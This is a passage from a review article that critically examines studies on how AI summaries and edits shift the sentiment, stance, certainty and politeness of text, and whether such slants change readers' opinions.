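| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These invented summaries add no positivity, yet their apparent shifts are as large as those in the audit. The shifts are also small for excellent hotels and largest for mediocre ones, much as in the audit. This does not prove that TripAdvisor's summaries are faithful or obviously explain the wider gap for hotels with few reviews. Scoring the reviews and summaries sentence by sentence, then averaging, would remove much of the problem.

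Holtz (2026) discusses the audit in *Generative AI as a market intermediary* and asks whether the result would hold with other measures of sentiment. He also objects that evidence from one website and one summarizer cannot support a general claim that AI amplifies favorable language.

### How Amazon's summaries select opinions

Amazon says its summaries highlight the features and sentiment "frequently mentioned" in customer reviews, so they are selective by design. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, describe the process based on an account by Amazon's engineers. Software finds common keywords and rates the sentiment of the reviews that mention each one. It then labels each keyword positive, neutral or negative overall, and a small language model turns the results into a paragraph.

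Labeling whole features this way could exaggerate the majority view before the language model writes anything. If 75% of the comments about a camera's battery, autofocus, menus and picture quality are favorable, all four features might be labeled positive and the paragraph would contain only praise, just as it might contain only criticism if 75% were unfavorable. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) shows a summary of this kind in an experiment that used material from Amazon. It praises a camera's picture quality, autofocus, versatility, reliability, battery life and ease of use, and mentions no drawbacks.

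Zhai and Ching argue that selecting common themes also favors fake reviews. People paid to praise a product tend to mention the same general merits, while real customers describe more varied experiences. In a collection of older Amazon reviews, about 50% of the probable fakes fell into clusters with a common theme, compared with 44% of genuine five-star reviews and 42% of all genuine reviews. The fakes were also longer and more positive than genuine reviews, including five-star ones.

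Zhai and Ching then examined 16,921 products on Amazon in September 2025. Products more likely to have fake reviews had more positive summaries than others in the same category with similar star ratings. The pattern disappeared among expensive products, for which fake reviews cost more because sellers usually refund the reviewer's purchase. This supports their explanation, although they had to infer which products had fake reviews from signs such as the seller and a credibility grade from another website.

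The Amazon study compares some products with others, so it does not show that Amazon's summaries are too positive on average. The Star's *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023) reported merchants' complaints, a few months after the feature launched, that the summaries were too negative. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Merchants Give Low Marks to AI-Powered Review Highlights*, Bloomberg examined dozens of summaries and found them inconsistent, with only some highlighting critical feedback.

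A website can also make its summaries positive on purpose. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes an experiment with 152,634 users of a car-sales platform between November 2024 and August 2025. Some summaries gave both good and bad points, and others gave only good ones. An audit of the positive-only summaries would find a strong positive lean, caused by the platform's choice of format rather than a tendency of the language model.

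## How edits change a writer's stance, tone and criticism

When a model edits a person's writing, it can change which side the text supports, how certain it sounds, or how strongly it criticizes something. These changes affect what readers think the writer believes.

### Essays written with a model's help

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the US to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write unaided and 55 to write with access to gpt-4o-mini, which participants could use as much or as little as they liked. Another model, gpt-4o, then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

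Of the 55 people with access to the model, 28 reported that it had written less than 40% of their text, and 12 of these refused to let it write any. The remaining 27 were heavy users. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who wrote unaided. If the published test statistic compares these shares, they were roughly 42% for the unaided writers and 71% for the heavy users.

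Access to the model was random, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a strong opinion might be more willing to let a model write for them, so heavy users could write more neutral essays even if the model changed nobody's stance. For example, say 44% of people in each group would have written a neutral essay anyway (20 of 45 and 24 of 55). If 18 of those 24 became heavy users, 18 of the 27 heavy users (67%) would write neutral essays, and heavy use would seem to make neutral essays 50% more common.

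Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but the study is too small for that comparison to be conclusive. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as unaided writers did, an increase from 42% to 71% among heavy users would mean a difference of only about 14 percentage points between the full groups, with a *p*-value of about 0.15.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavy users' essays failed to convey their actual opinions, but the study had no separate measure of those opinions, because its rating questions covered AI and writing habits, not money and happiness. Heavy users did rate their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than unaided writers rated theirs, though both groups were about equally satisfied with the result.

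### Five ways of asking for an edit

The editing experiment avoids this selection problem because the students had finished their drafts before any model saw them. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, and used the students' own revisions as the human baseline. They gave the models five kinds of instruction.

| Type of edit | What the prompt asked for |
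|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar length |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Treat the text as a first paragraph and write the rest |
| Expansion | Add detail and depth to the ideas |

The "minimal" prompt was a request for a rewrite, not for minimal changes, so the large changes it produced don't show that models ignore requests for a light edit. The grammar prompt is a better test, and it produced much smaller changes. When the models worked without the experts' comments, one measure of change in meaning was 0.051 for gpt-5-mini's grammar edits and 0.240 for its "minimal" ones. The figures for gemini-2.5-flash were 0.039 and 0.347.

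Adding the experts' comments to the grammar prompt roughly tripled its effect on a second measure, from 0.013 to 0.042 for gpt-5-mini. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so some of the change probably came from the model following advice to revise the content.

### What a common direction means

Abdulhai and colleagues measured these changes with embeddings, the lists of numbers described earlier. Subtracting the draft's embedding from the revision's gives the direction and size of the edit. Edits in unrelated directions nearly cancel when averaged across essays. The models' edits did not cancel, so they had something in common, but the numbers have no labels to identify what it was.

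A simplified embedding might have only two numbers, one for formality and one for support for self-driving cars. If one edit changes them by +0.3 and +0.1, and another by +0.3 and −0.1, the average change is +0.3 in formality and zero in support, so the edits share a strong direction that is unrelated to stance.

Real edits changed style a great deal. In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%, while the students changed each part of speech by less than 5%. The edited essays also moved into a region of the embedding space that contained no human essays, which suggests that their style changed and not only their stance. The students had written essays both for and against self-driving cars, so an essay that changed only its stance should have moved toward the human essays that held the new position.

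The edits may also have shifted the essays' stance. Researchers could check by finding the direction that separates the students' favorable essays from their unfavorable ones, then measuring how far each edit moved an essay along it. They could also have people label each essay's position before and after editing.

Abdulhai and colleagues believe that the edits moved essays toward support for self-driving cars, but they base this on examples. One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". In a grammar edit, claude-haiku changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which contradicts the conclusion it kept, that America is not ready. The edit also made that conclusion firmer by dropping "perhaps", but less final by adding that the country will be ready once it can introduce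 the cars efficiently.

This edit clearly changed the student's meaning, but it could be a random error. gpt-5-mini also revised an essay that already favored self-driving cars and condensed its four objections into a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. Two examples cannot establish a lean, which would require counting how many of the 86 essays became more favorable and how many became less so.

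### How sentiment can fall by 15% and rise by 629%

*CLEAR* used the same student essays, along with other arguments in English and German, and measured sentiment directly. When Llama 3.1 rewrote the texts, average sentiment fell slightly, from 13.18% to 11.39% of the maximum positive score, yet the mean percentage shift was +628.55% and the median was −14.59%. Three invented texts show how dividing by a single source score close to zero can produce this contradiction.

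| | Source | Rewrite | Signed shift | Percentage shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.200 | 0.160 | −0.040 | −20% |
| Text B | 0.100 | 0.080 | −0.020 | −20% |
| Text C | 0.001 | 0.011 | +0.010 | +1,000% |
| Mean | 0.100 | 0.084 | −0.017 | +320% |

Text C has the smallest shift but determines the sign of the average percentage. The median, −20%, describes the typical text much better.

A single text could account for the whole of the +628.55%. The published shares of positive, negative and neutral shifts fit a total of 769 texts, so the percentage shifts must add up to about 483,000. One text that moved from 0.00001 to 0.05 would contribute about 500,000. *CLEAR* does mention a human-written essay with a score of almost zero. (The total of 769 also implies 355 negative shifts, so the printed count of 335 is probably a typo.)

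The fall of 0.018 in average sentiment is the better guide, and it is small. *CLEAR* interprets it as a move toward neutral. That is plausible because the original texts were positive on average and the rewrites kept about 86% of that positivity, but a slight negative slant would also lower the average. When students revised their own essays, average sentiment stayed at 0.11 through all three drafts.

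English texts scored as less positive after rewriting, while a set of short German texts scored as much more positive. The sentiment scores for the two languages were on different scales, so this difference might come from the scoring rather than the rewriting.

### Whether edits make claims more certain

An edit can keep a writer's position and still change how firmly the text asserts it. In one report, a radiologist listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature of an X-ray, but a paraphrase by Qwen3 8B presented the disease as the cause.

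*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens with 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. Five models paraphrased each sentence, rewrote the scientific ones in newspaper style, and simplified the medical ones for patients. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether each source or its rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was which. In a check with 129 people, the model's judgments had a correlation of 0.47 with the group's average, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's.

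Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Gpt-5.4-nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it in the medical sentences, but did both almost equally often in the scientific ones. Llama 3.3 70B did both equally often in the scientific sentences and lowered certainty more often than it raised it in the medical ones.

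If a test contains many hedged sentences, it could find a rise in certainty even when the model only moves every sentence toward a middle level. Belem and colleagues checked for this by comparing equally large groups of uncertain and certain sentences. On science, every model except gpt-5.4-nano raised certainty in 50–75% of the uncertain sentences but lowered it in only 20–50% of the certain ones. For most models, movement toward the middle therefore does not explain the whole rise.

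Larger models leaned in different directions. Each percentage below is the published rate of all changes minus the published rate of increases.

| Model | Science as news: raised | Science as news: lowered | Medical paraphrase: raised | Medical paraphrase: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

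When gpt-5.4 turned scientific findings into news, it lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it. On medical sentences, it raised certainty much more often than it lowered it, so the direction of a model's changes can depend on the type of text and the request.

Repeated editing worsened the lean toward greater certainty in medical sentences, with Claude Haiku 4.5 raising certainty in 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In the scientific sentences, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase. An instruction to preserve certainty roughly balanced the increases and decreases in the scientific sentences, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty of their source.

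A later study, Kaliutau's *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), tested whether models notice when a claim has been strengthened. He changed one expression in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly" to "exactly" or "some" to "all", and asked four judge models whether the altered passage preserved the original's meaning. Because he chose the changes himself, the study does not show whether models' own edits lean in one direction.

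Judges missed far more of the changes when another model had reworded the rest of the passage, even though the altered sentence stayed the same. The rate of wrong approvals rose by 23 percentage points for GLM 5.3 Flash and by 60 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek approved one passage after describing the change from "often" to "always" as minor. A polished rewrite can therefore hide a strengthened claim from an automatic check. However, a review of 24 rewrites found that 20 may have changed the meaning in other ways, so the new wording may not be the only reason the judges missed more changes.

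### Politer wording and weaker complaints

An edit can make a criticism harsher by making it more certain, as when "the handle may be unsafe" becomes "the handle is unsafe". Polishing usually also makes the tone more polite, which is easy to mistake for a weaker complaint. These invented edits of one message to a kettle company show that politeness and the strength of a complaint can change separately.

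| Version | Text | Politer? | Weaker complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Your useless kettle burned my hand twice. I want a refund. | | |
| Edit 1 | Your kettle has burned my hand twice. Please send me a refund. | Yes | No |
| Edit 2 | Your useless kettle gets a bit warm. Sort it out. | No | Yes |
| Edit 3 | The kettle's handle can get warm. Any advice would be welcome. | Yes | Yes |

Edit 1 removes the insult but keeps the injury, the product at fault and the demand for money. Edit 3 would probably score as only slightly more polite than Edit 1, but the company could answer it just by recommending oven gloves.

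There is good evidence that some models make hostile messages more polite. In the polishing experiment by Chen and Chen, described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B almost erased the differences between hostile messages. It removed swearing from 82% of the messages that contained it, exclamation marks from 71% and intensifying words from 65%. A classifier rated the rudest fifth of a set of requests 0.70 standard deviations more polite after polishing, compared with 0.22 for the politest fifth.

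The effect depends heavily on the model. Asked to polish the same messages, Qwen3-14B changed only 10% of the words and word fragments, and the classifier's ratings of toxicity and politeness remained almost as accurate as before. An instruction to preserve the writer's tone worked with one model, which did so by changing almost nothing, and failed with another. Llama-3.1-8B also refused to rewrite 7.5% of the comments in the toxicity test, nearly all of them at the hostile end of the scale.

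It is less clear whether the complaints became weaker. The classifier could still tell positive messages from negative ones as well as before, so polishing did not generally turn criticism into praise. But a message can stay negative while losing its force or its target. One commenter wrote that "some drunk moron will start another one soon". Llama changed this to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which removes both the insult and the claim that a person will be to blame.

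Polishing can also remove information that readers can't recover, even if they allow for the polite style. Chen and Chen retrained their classifier on polished messages so that it could learn what hostility looks like after editing, but it recovered only 39% of the toxicity signal that Llama's polishing had removed, because messages with different levels of hostility had become nearly the same text. The classifier is a stand-in for human readers, who might recover more when they read the polished messages in context.

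Making an email more polite may leave its message intact. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which players write workplace emails as a human resources officer. In one task, they have to refuse a new employee's request for a private office without discouraging him. Models that rewrote players' emails made them more formal and empathetic. In the office task, players' emails passed nearly every time after GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Haiku rewrote them, compared with 40% of the emails those models wrote themselves.

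An email passed only if it achieved its goal, so the rewrites presumably kept the refusals. Nguyen and colleagues believe that many players had the right message in the wrong tone. But GPT-4o judged which emails passed, and other models sometimes gave different verdicts. The tasks also favor diplomatic emails, whereas a customer complaining to an unresponsive company may need to be blunt. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that a Qwen 3 model could not make its own emails blunt and informal until it was given human examples.

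A rewrite that makes criticism politer can be judged a success even if it weakens the criticism. In *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), GPT-3.5 rewrote 35 toxic sentences from peer reviews of research papers, with the aim of keeping the criticism. The researchers judged 28 of the rewrites favorably, based on whether the sentences had become less toxic. One approved rewrite changed "I find this assumption absurd" to "I respectfully disagree with this assumption". This is politer but weaker, because "absurd" means that the assumption is plainly wrong and "disagree" means only that the reviewer has a different view. The rewrite could have removed the scorn and kept the judgment by saying "This assumption is clearly wrong".

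People find it easier to agree about politeness than about whether a rewrite kept the original meaning. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), two researchers classified 52 statements from a social game, most of them rewritten to be more or less polite. They agreed well on the type of politeness (Cohen's kappa of 0.77) but hardly at all on whether the meaning was the same (0.14), because one of them judged far more often that meaning had been lost.

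Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, had a similar problem with scientific claims. Four researchers judged 81.8% of the rewrites they checked to be consistent with the original, but often disagreed about which ones were not. The share judged consistent was lowest, at 74.5%, when the model was asked to make a claim more appealing to reviewers.

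Raters might agree more if they answered narrower questions. For a complaint, they could record what went wrong, how serious it was, who was responsible and what the writer wanted, and rate the politeness separately. None of these experiments did this, so they show that models often make criticism more polite, but not how often the models weaken it.

### Why higher review scores are not evidence about editing

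*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) used Pangram's commercial AI-text detector to label about 75,000 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference. The detector classified 15,899 of them as fully AI-generated, and these gave higher scores on average than human-written reviews. The higher scores could be read as large-scale evidence of softened criticism.

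The difference is often overstated. Abdulhai and colleagues write in their abstract that machine-written reviews gave scores a full point higher, but their results section lists averages of 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 10. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports a full-point gap in the same data, but between scores for human-written and AI-generated papers.

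Abdulhai and colleagues compared one human-written and one machine-written review of each paper, so differences in paper quality can't explain the gap of 0.30. Differences between the reviewers could, because those who let a model write their review may have been busier, less expert or more generous, and might have given higher scores even without it.

Emi argues that if reviewers had used AI only to reword their own opinions, their average scores would match those of other reviewers, so they must have let AI judge the papers too. This assumes that reviewers who use AI would otherwise score papers like everyone else. It also fits poorly with the scores models give when they review papers alone. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had models review 60 papers from the same conference. GPT-5.1's scores averaged 7.3 and Claude's 6.1,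 compared with 4.3 for human reviewers. The supposedly machine-written reviews averaged 4.43, much closer to the human figure, which suggests that many reviewers may have chosen the score themselves and used a model for the text. Different models or prompts could also explain why these scores were lower than those of GPT-5.1 and Claude.

The labels are uncertain too. *Sem-Detect* (2026) applied another detector to reviews of about 600 of the papers. That detector classified 5% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and 61% as human reviews refined by AI. Pangram's detector put those shares at 24% and 32%. If the new detector is more accurate, many of the reviews labeled machine-written began as human drafts.

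Even perfect labels would not show what editing does, because there is no earlier draft to compare with the published review. Reviewers also enter the score separately, so a model could soften every criticism in the text without changing the score. A direct test would have a model polish reviews that people had written and scored, then ask other researchers to guess the score from either the original or the polished text. If the guesses were higher for the polished versions, the editing would have made the criticism seem milder.

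## Whether slanted summaries change readers' opinions

A slant that is measurable across thousands of summaries can still be too small to change anyone's opinion. Its effect depends on how strong it is, how much readers respond to it, and whether they read the summaries.

A direct test would compare the opinions of readers given a model's ordinary summaries with those of readers given faithful summaries of the same texts. None of the experiments below makes exactly this comparison. Some use texts that researchers slanted on purpose, and others compare a model's text with something other than a faithful summary.

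### How far a deliberate slant moves people

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results pages on debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, some had one stressing harms, and some had none. The table shows the effect of each kind of summary on readers, compared with no summary, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

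| Outcome | Benefits stressed | Harms stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | +0.09 | −0.21 |
| Support for a related policy | +0.04 | −0.23 |

The effects of +0.09 and +0.04 could be due to chance. A direct comparison found no significant difference in strength between the two kinds of summary, so these results don't establish that warnings persuade better than praise. Moving the harm summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations.

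Attitudes differed by about 0.52 standard deviations between people who read a health summary about benefits and people who read one about harms. The leans in real products are much smaller than the difference between those two summaries. Edge's summaries of political news, for example, moved left by an average of 0.044 on a four-point scale, or about 1% of its length. If the two health summaries were at opposite ends of such a scale, and readers responded in proportion, Edge's lean would move opinions by about 0.006 standard deviations. An experiment would need more than 400,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. This estimate is crude because readers may respond differently to health and political summaries. A reader who gets one badly slanted summary could also be affected much more.

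### GPT-4o's accounts of history

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested slant that nobody had asked the model for. In their preregistered experiment, 1,912 Americans each read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led to university departments of ethnic studies.

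Participants read either Wikipedia's text or a GPT-4o version with a default, liberal or conservative framing. They then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. Shu and colleagues scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
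| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default text moved opinions half as far as the deliberately liberal one. The average opinions of default-text readers and Wikipedia readers were both about halfway between "moderate" and "somewhat liberal", although Shu and colleagues describe the difference as a shift from the first toward the second. A difference of this size would result if one reader in ten moved one step on the scale. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random reader of the default text would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the text had no effect. If the four groups were equal in size, the 95% interval for the effect size *d* would run from about 0.01 to 0.27.

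When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default text had no significant effect on any of them. In a further analysis, they found moderate evidence that it had no effect in each group. This is hard to reconcile with the overall result, which is roughly an average of the three. The separate groups are smaller, so a real effect of 0.10 would be easy to miss. Alternatively, slightly more liberals may have read the default text by chance, which would raise the overall average but not the averages within each group. The effect of the liberal text is more certain because it was between 0.18 and 0.21 in all three groups. The conservative text had a significant effect only on conservatives.

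Shu and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a historian and teacher, and it wrote an account of each event from what it had learned in training instead of condensing a text. It therefore had more freedom than a summarizer to choose facts, and there was no source text to calculate a signed shift from. The comparison with Wikipedia also can't show whether GPT-4o or Wikipedia was closer to neutral. However, GPT-4o tended to use a liberal framing for many similar events too, which suggests that the difference came at least partly from the model.

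The effect probably depended on the choice of events. Karell said in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) that the researchers chose events few people know about, and that texts about the attacks of September 11, 2001 would probably have had no effect. Xu and colleagues' results partly support this. Summaries stressing benefits changed attitudes more among people who knew less about the issue, but summaries stressing harms showed no such pattern.

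### Summaries of online discussions

A summary can influence readers even if it has no lean. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, tested this with 144 people and two kinds of AI summary of online political discussions. One kind showed the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, and the other described the main arguments in words. According to CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, the experiment used six Reddit-style threads written with GPT-4.5. The commenters held strong views for or against the topic, and the threads were either civil or toxic.

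Showing participants the percentages made them conform to the majority more than reading the comments alone did. Accurate percentages have a signed shift of zero, so a test for slant would not flag them. The percentages also describe only the people who commented, whose views may be unusual.

The written summaries had the opposite effect. They made polarized threads seem more balanced than they were, and participants changed their opinions less. A summary could have this effect if it gives a large majority and a small minority equal space. Summaries like this can change what people believe even if they don't favor one side on average. Whether this is harmful is debatable, since readers may be better off when strangers sway them less, but they also get a false idea of what those strangers think.

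Summaries did not significantly affect participants' willingness to join a discussion, but the tone of the thread did. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries reduced engagement in two preregistered experiments on simulated social media. Users' comments also became more similar to the AI summary. A slant could spread from summaries into later posts this way, though a comment can repeat a summary's topics and vocabulary without adopting its opinion.

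### Rewritten news and readers' emotions

In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) studied whether readers notice slant. They used GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 to rewrite a news article about the US disaster agency FEMA, with either neutral or extreme sentiment and either balanced or one-sided framing. A separate group of 45 people read each version, including the original. The table shows their average ratings before they learned that a model had changed the article.

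| Version | Disgust (1–5) | Anxiety (1–5) | Perceived bias (1–7) | Trustworthiness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.62 | 2.84 | 5.00 | 5.38 |
| Neutral, balanced | 3.07 | 3.07 | 4.80 | 5.27 |
| Neutral, one-sided | 2.80 | 3.20 | 5.02 | 5.20 |
| Extreme, balanced | 3.36 | 3.40 | 5.36 | 5.44 |
| Extreme, one-sided | 3.36 | 3.53 | 5.16 | 5.42 |

Extreme language made readers more disgusted and anxious but hardly changed how biased or trustworthy they found the article. If this is typical, readers can react to slanted text without noticing the slant, and so have no reason to correct for it.

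But the lack of change in the bias and trust ratings is only weak evidence of no effect. With 45 people per version, a comparison of two versions could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, which is four times the effect of GPT-4o's default history texts. The one-sided versions may also not have been very one-sided. Khatiwada and colleagues' measure rates how evenly sentences are divided among supportive, neutral and critical, and an equal split scores 1.58. The balanced versions scored 1.40 and 1.37, and the one-sided versions scored 1.30 and 1.22.

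Some participants may not have read carefully. Khatiwada and colleagues discarded 115 of the 225 sets of written answers, for reasons including copied text and AI-generated replies, but kept everyone's ratings. Oddly, participants rated even the original article as both fairly biased and fairly trustworthy.

Readers of the rewritten versions rated the article, learned that a model had changed it, saw the original, and then rated the article again. According to the paper's abstract, disclosure modestly improved trust, but the results section reports that trust fell by about 0.26 points. Either the disclosure or seeing the original could equally have caused the fall.

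None of the ratings measured opinions about FEMA itself, so the experiment can't show whether the rewrites persuaded anyone.

### Buying a product after reading a summary

Alessa and colleagues tested how summaries of product reviews affect buying decisions. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy*, 70 people took part, and those who read a model's summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews.

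This is by far the largest effect in these experiments, but it may not be typical of ordinary summaries. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that the reviews in the experiment were very positive or very negative, and that models changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases overall. Even if every such change favored the product and persuaded one more person to buy it, the difference would be 26.5 percentage points, not the 32 observed. Either the summaries in the experiment were more slanted than usual, or something else about them also encouraged people to buy. For example, a short text with fewer details might give readers fewer reasons to hesitate. A third group reading short, faithful summaries would have separated the effect of slant from the effect of length.

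### Weibo's natural experiment

Participants in experiments like these have agreed to read the summaries. Liu and Zhang instead looked for an effect on a real platform, Weibo, where summaries were much more positive than the posts they were based on. In late 2024, only some trending hashtags had a summary, so Liu and Zhang could compare 2,209 hashtags with summaries to 2,728 without.

They used a method called difference-in-differences:

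*effect = (change in sentiment with a summary) − (change in sentiment without one)*

Suppose the average sentiment of posts rises from 0.60 to 0.65 under hashtags with positive summaries, and from 0.20 to 0.22 under hashtags without summaries. The estimated effect is 0.05 − 0.02, or +0.03. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influences all hashtags equally, such as a change of mood as topics stop trending.

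The estimated effect on later posts was −0.041 (standard error 0.041) for positive summaries and 0.013 (standard error 0.059) for negative ones. Neither estimate is statistically significant, and both have the opposite sign to the one that copying the summary's tone would produce. The results were similar when Liu and Zhang matched hashtags on features such as topic and popularity.

The 95% interval for positive summaries runs from −0.12 to +0.04 on a scale from about −2 to +2. If the method's assumptions hold, this rules out all but a very small positive effect on the average post. But the average includes everyone who posted, and many of them may never have seen the summary. To read one, users had to open the hashtag in the mobile app, scroll down to a folded box and click it to open a new page. If a summary affects only the people who read it, then

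*average effect = share of posters who read it × effect on those readers*

| Share of posters who read the summary | Largest positive effect on readers within the interval |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.79 |

Liu and Zhang do not report how many people opened the summaries. If only one poster in 20 did, the summaries could have had a large effect on those who read them. The study also can't detect opinion changes in people who read a summary but posted nothing, or changes that didn't affect the tone of people's posts.

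Regression to the mean could also hide an effect. Liu and Zhang divided the hashtags by whether their summaries were positive or negative. Hashtags with positive summaries would tend to start with unusually positive posts, and later posts would tend to be less positive even if the summary had no influence. This would lower the estimate for positive summaries and raise the one for negative summaries. The two estimates have the signs that regression to the mean would produce, but chance could explain them just as well.

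### When a small effect repeats

Unlike random errors, a slant pushes all readers the same way, possibly every day. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell says the effects of GPT-4o's history texts are modest but could compound for people who use chatbots often. He told Dolan that this still needs testing.

Whether effects build up depends on how long they last. Suppose each summary moves a reader's opinion by *δ*, and a share *q* of the accumulated change survives until the next summary. The total change then levels off at

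*total = δ / (1 − q)*

If each summary has the effect of 0.006 standard deviations estimated above for Edge, the total effect is 0.012 standard deviations when half of the change persists each time, 0.06 when 90% persists, and 0.6 when 99% persists. The last figure is larger than the effect of any of the deliberately slanted texts. None of these experiments measured *q*. The formula also assumes that every summary has the same effect, but readers might learn to discount a familiar slant, or their opinions might reach a point where they can't shift any further. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves, although those systems were not summarizers.

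A lean can also build up as people influence one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues modeled a social network in which an AI system edits posts and each user's opinion is a mixture of an original view and the views in other people's edited posts. The weight users give to their original view is their stubbornness, *λ*, and *m* is the share of each opinion that survives editing, as in the formula for attenuation. If all users are equally stubborn and influence is evenly spread, then

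*final shift in average opinion = one-off shift × (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]*

With light editing (*m* = 0.9) and very open-minded users (*λ* = 0.1), the final shift is 4.7 times the one-off shift. With stubborn users (*λ* = 0.5), the final shift is 0.9 times the one-off shift, so the network slightly weakens the bias.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on real social networks, including part of Twitter with about 80,000 users. They based the edits on how Gemma 3 12B had changed real posts, but simulated the users' opinions and stubbornness. When 60% of users had their posts on abortion edited, the long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift.

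## Causes of the slant and attempts to reduce it

A remedy for one cause of slant may do nothing about another. For example, retraining a model will not help if the slant comes from a product's hidden instructions.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

To isolate a cause, an experiment has to change that cause and keep everything else the same.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
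|---|---|---|
| Training text | The text the model learns from | The model's design, the instructions and the sources |
| Preference tuning (training a model toward answers people rate highly) | Whether the model has had this training | Its earlier training, the instructions and the sources |
| Uneven attention to a long input | The order of the sources | The sources, the model and the instructions |
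| Product instructions | The hidden prompt | The model and the sources |
| Selection of sources | Which texts reach the model | The model and the instructions |

Much of the evidence about tuning comes from opinion questionnaires. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports that base models, which have only learned to continue text, scored close to neutral, and that versions trained to follow instructions scored further left in all three open-weight families tested. Park and Kim found that tuned models also reacted more strongly to outlet names than base models did, but the models were rating articles, not summarizing them. Neither result shows that tuning makes summaries lean. The earlier finding that preference tuning narrows the spread of sentiment does concern summaries, but it is evidence that tuning weakens sentiment, not that it shifts sentiment in one direction.

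*Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* cites an experiment that trained models further on partisan text. This gave the models a new slant that carried over to other tasks, but according to the paper, no one had yet studied whether it would carry over to summaries of opinions. The paper's own experiments, described below, measure how further training changes summaries.

Researchers have tested whether attention causes slant in summaries by reordering the sources, which had no significant effect on FairNews. Evidence about the other two causes is less direct. The three browsers that Xia and colleagues audited differ in both their underlying models and their instructions, so the audit can't show which difference made Edge tone down right-leaning articles more often. On Weibo, selecting posts accounted for only about a tenth of the shift toward positivity, but the researchers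 observed Weibo's choices and did not vary them.

### Asking for a fairer summary

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for balance. Cunningham and colleagues told five models to give equal attention to all speakers in a parliamentary debate, but this did not significantly change the effect of speaking order in any of them. The instruction also seems to have made GPT-5's summaries less faithful. The paper's regression coefficients imply that its faithfulness score fell from 0.50 to 0.32 for the first speaker, from 0.42 to 0.28 for a middle speaker and from 0.40 to 0.24 for the last.

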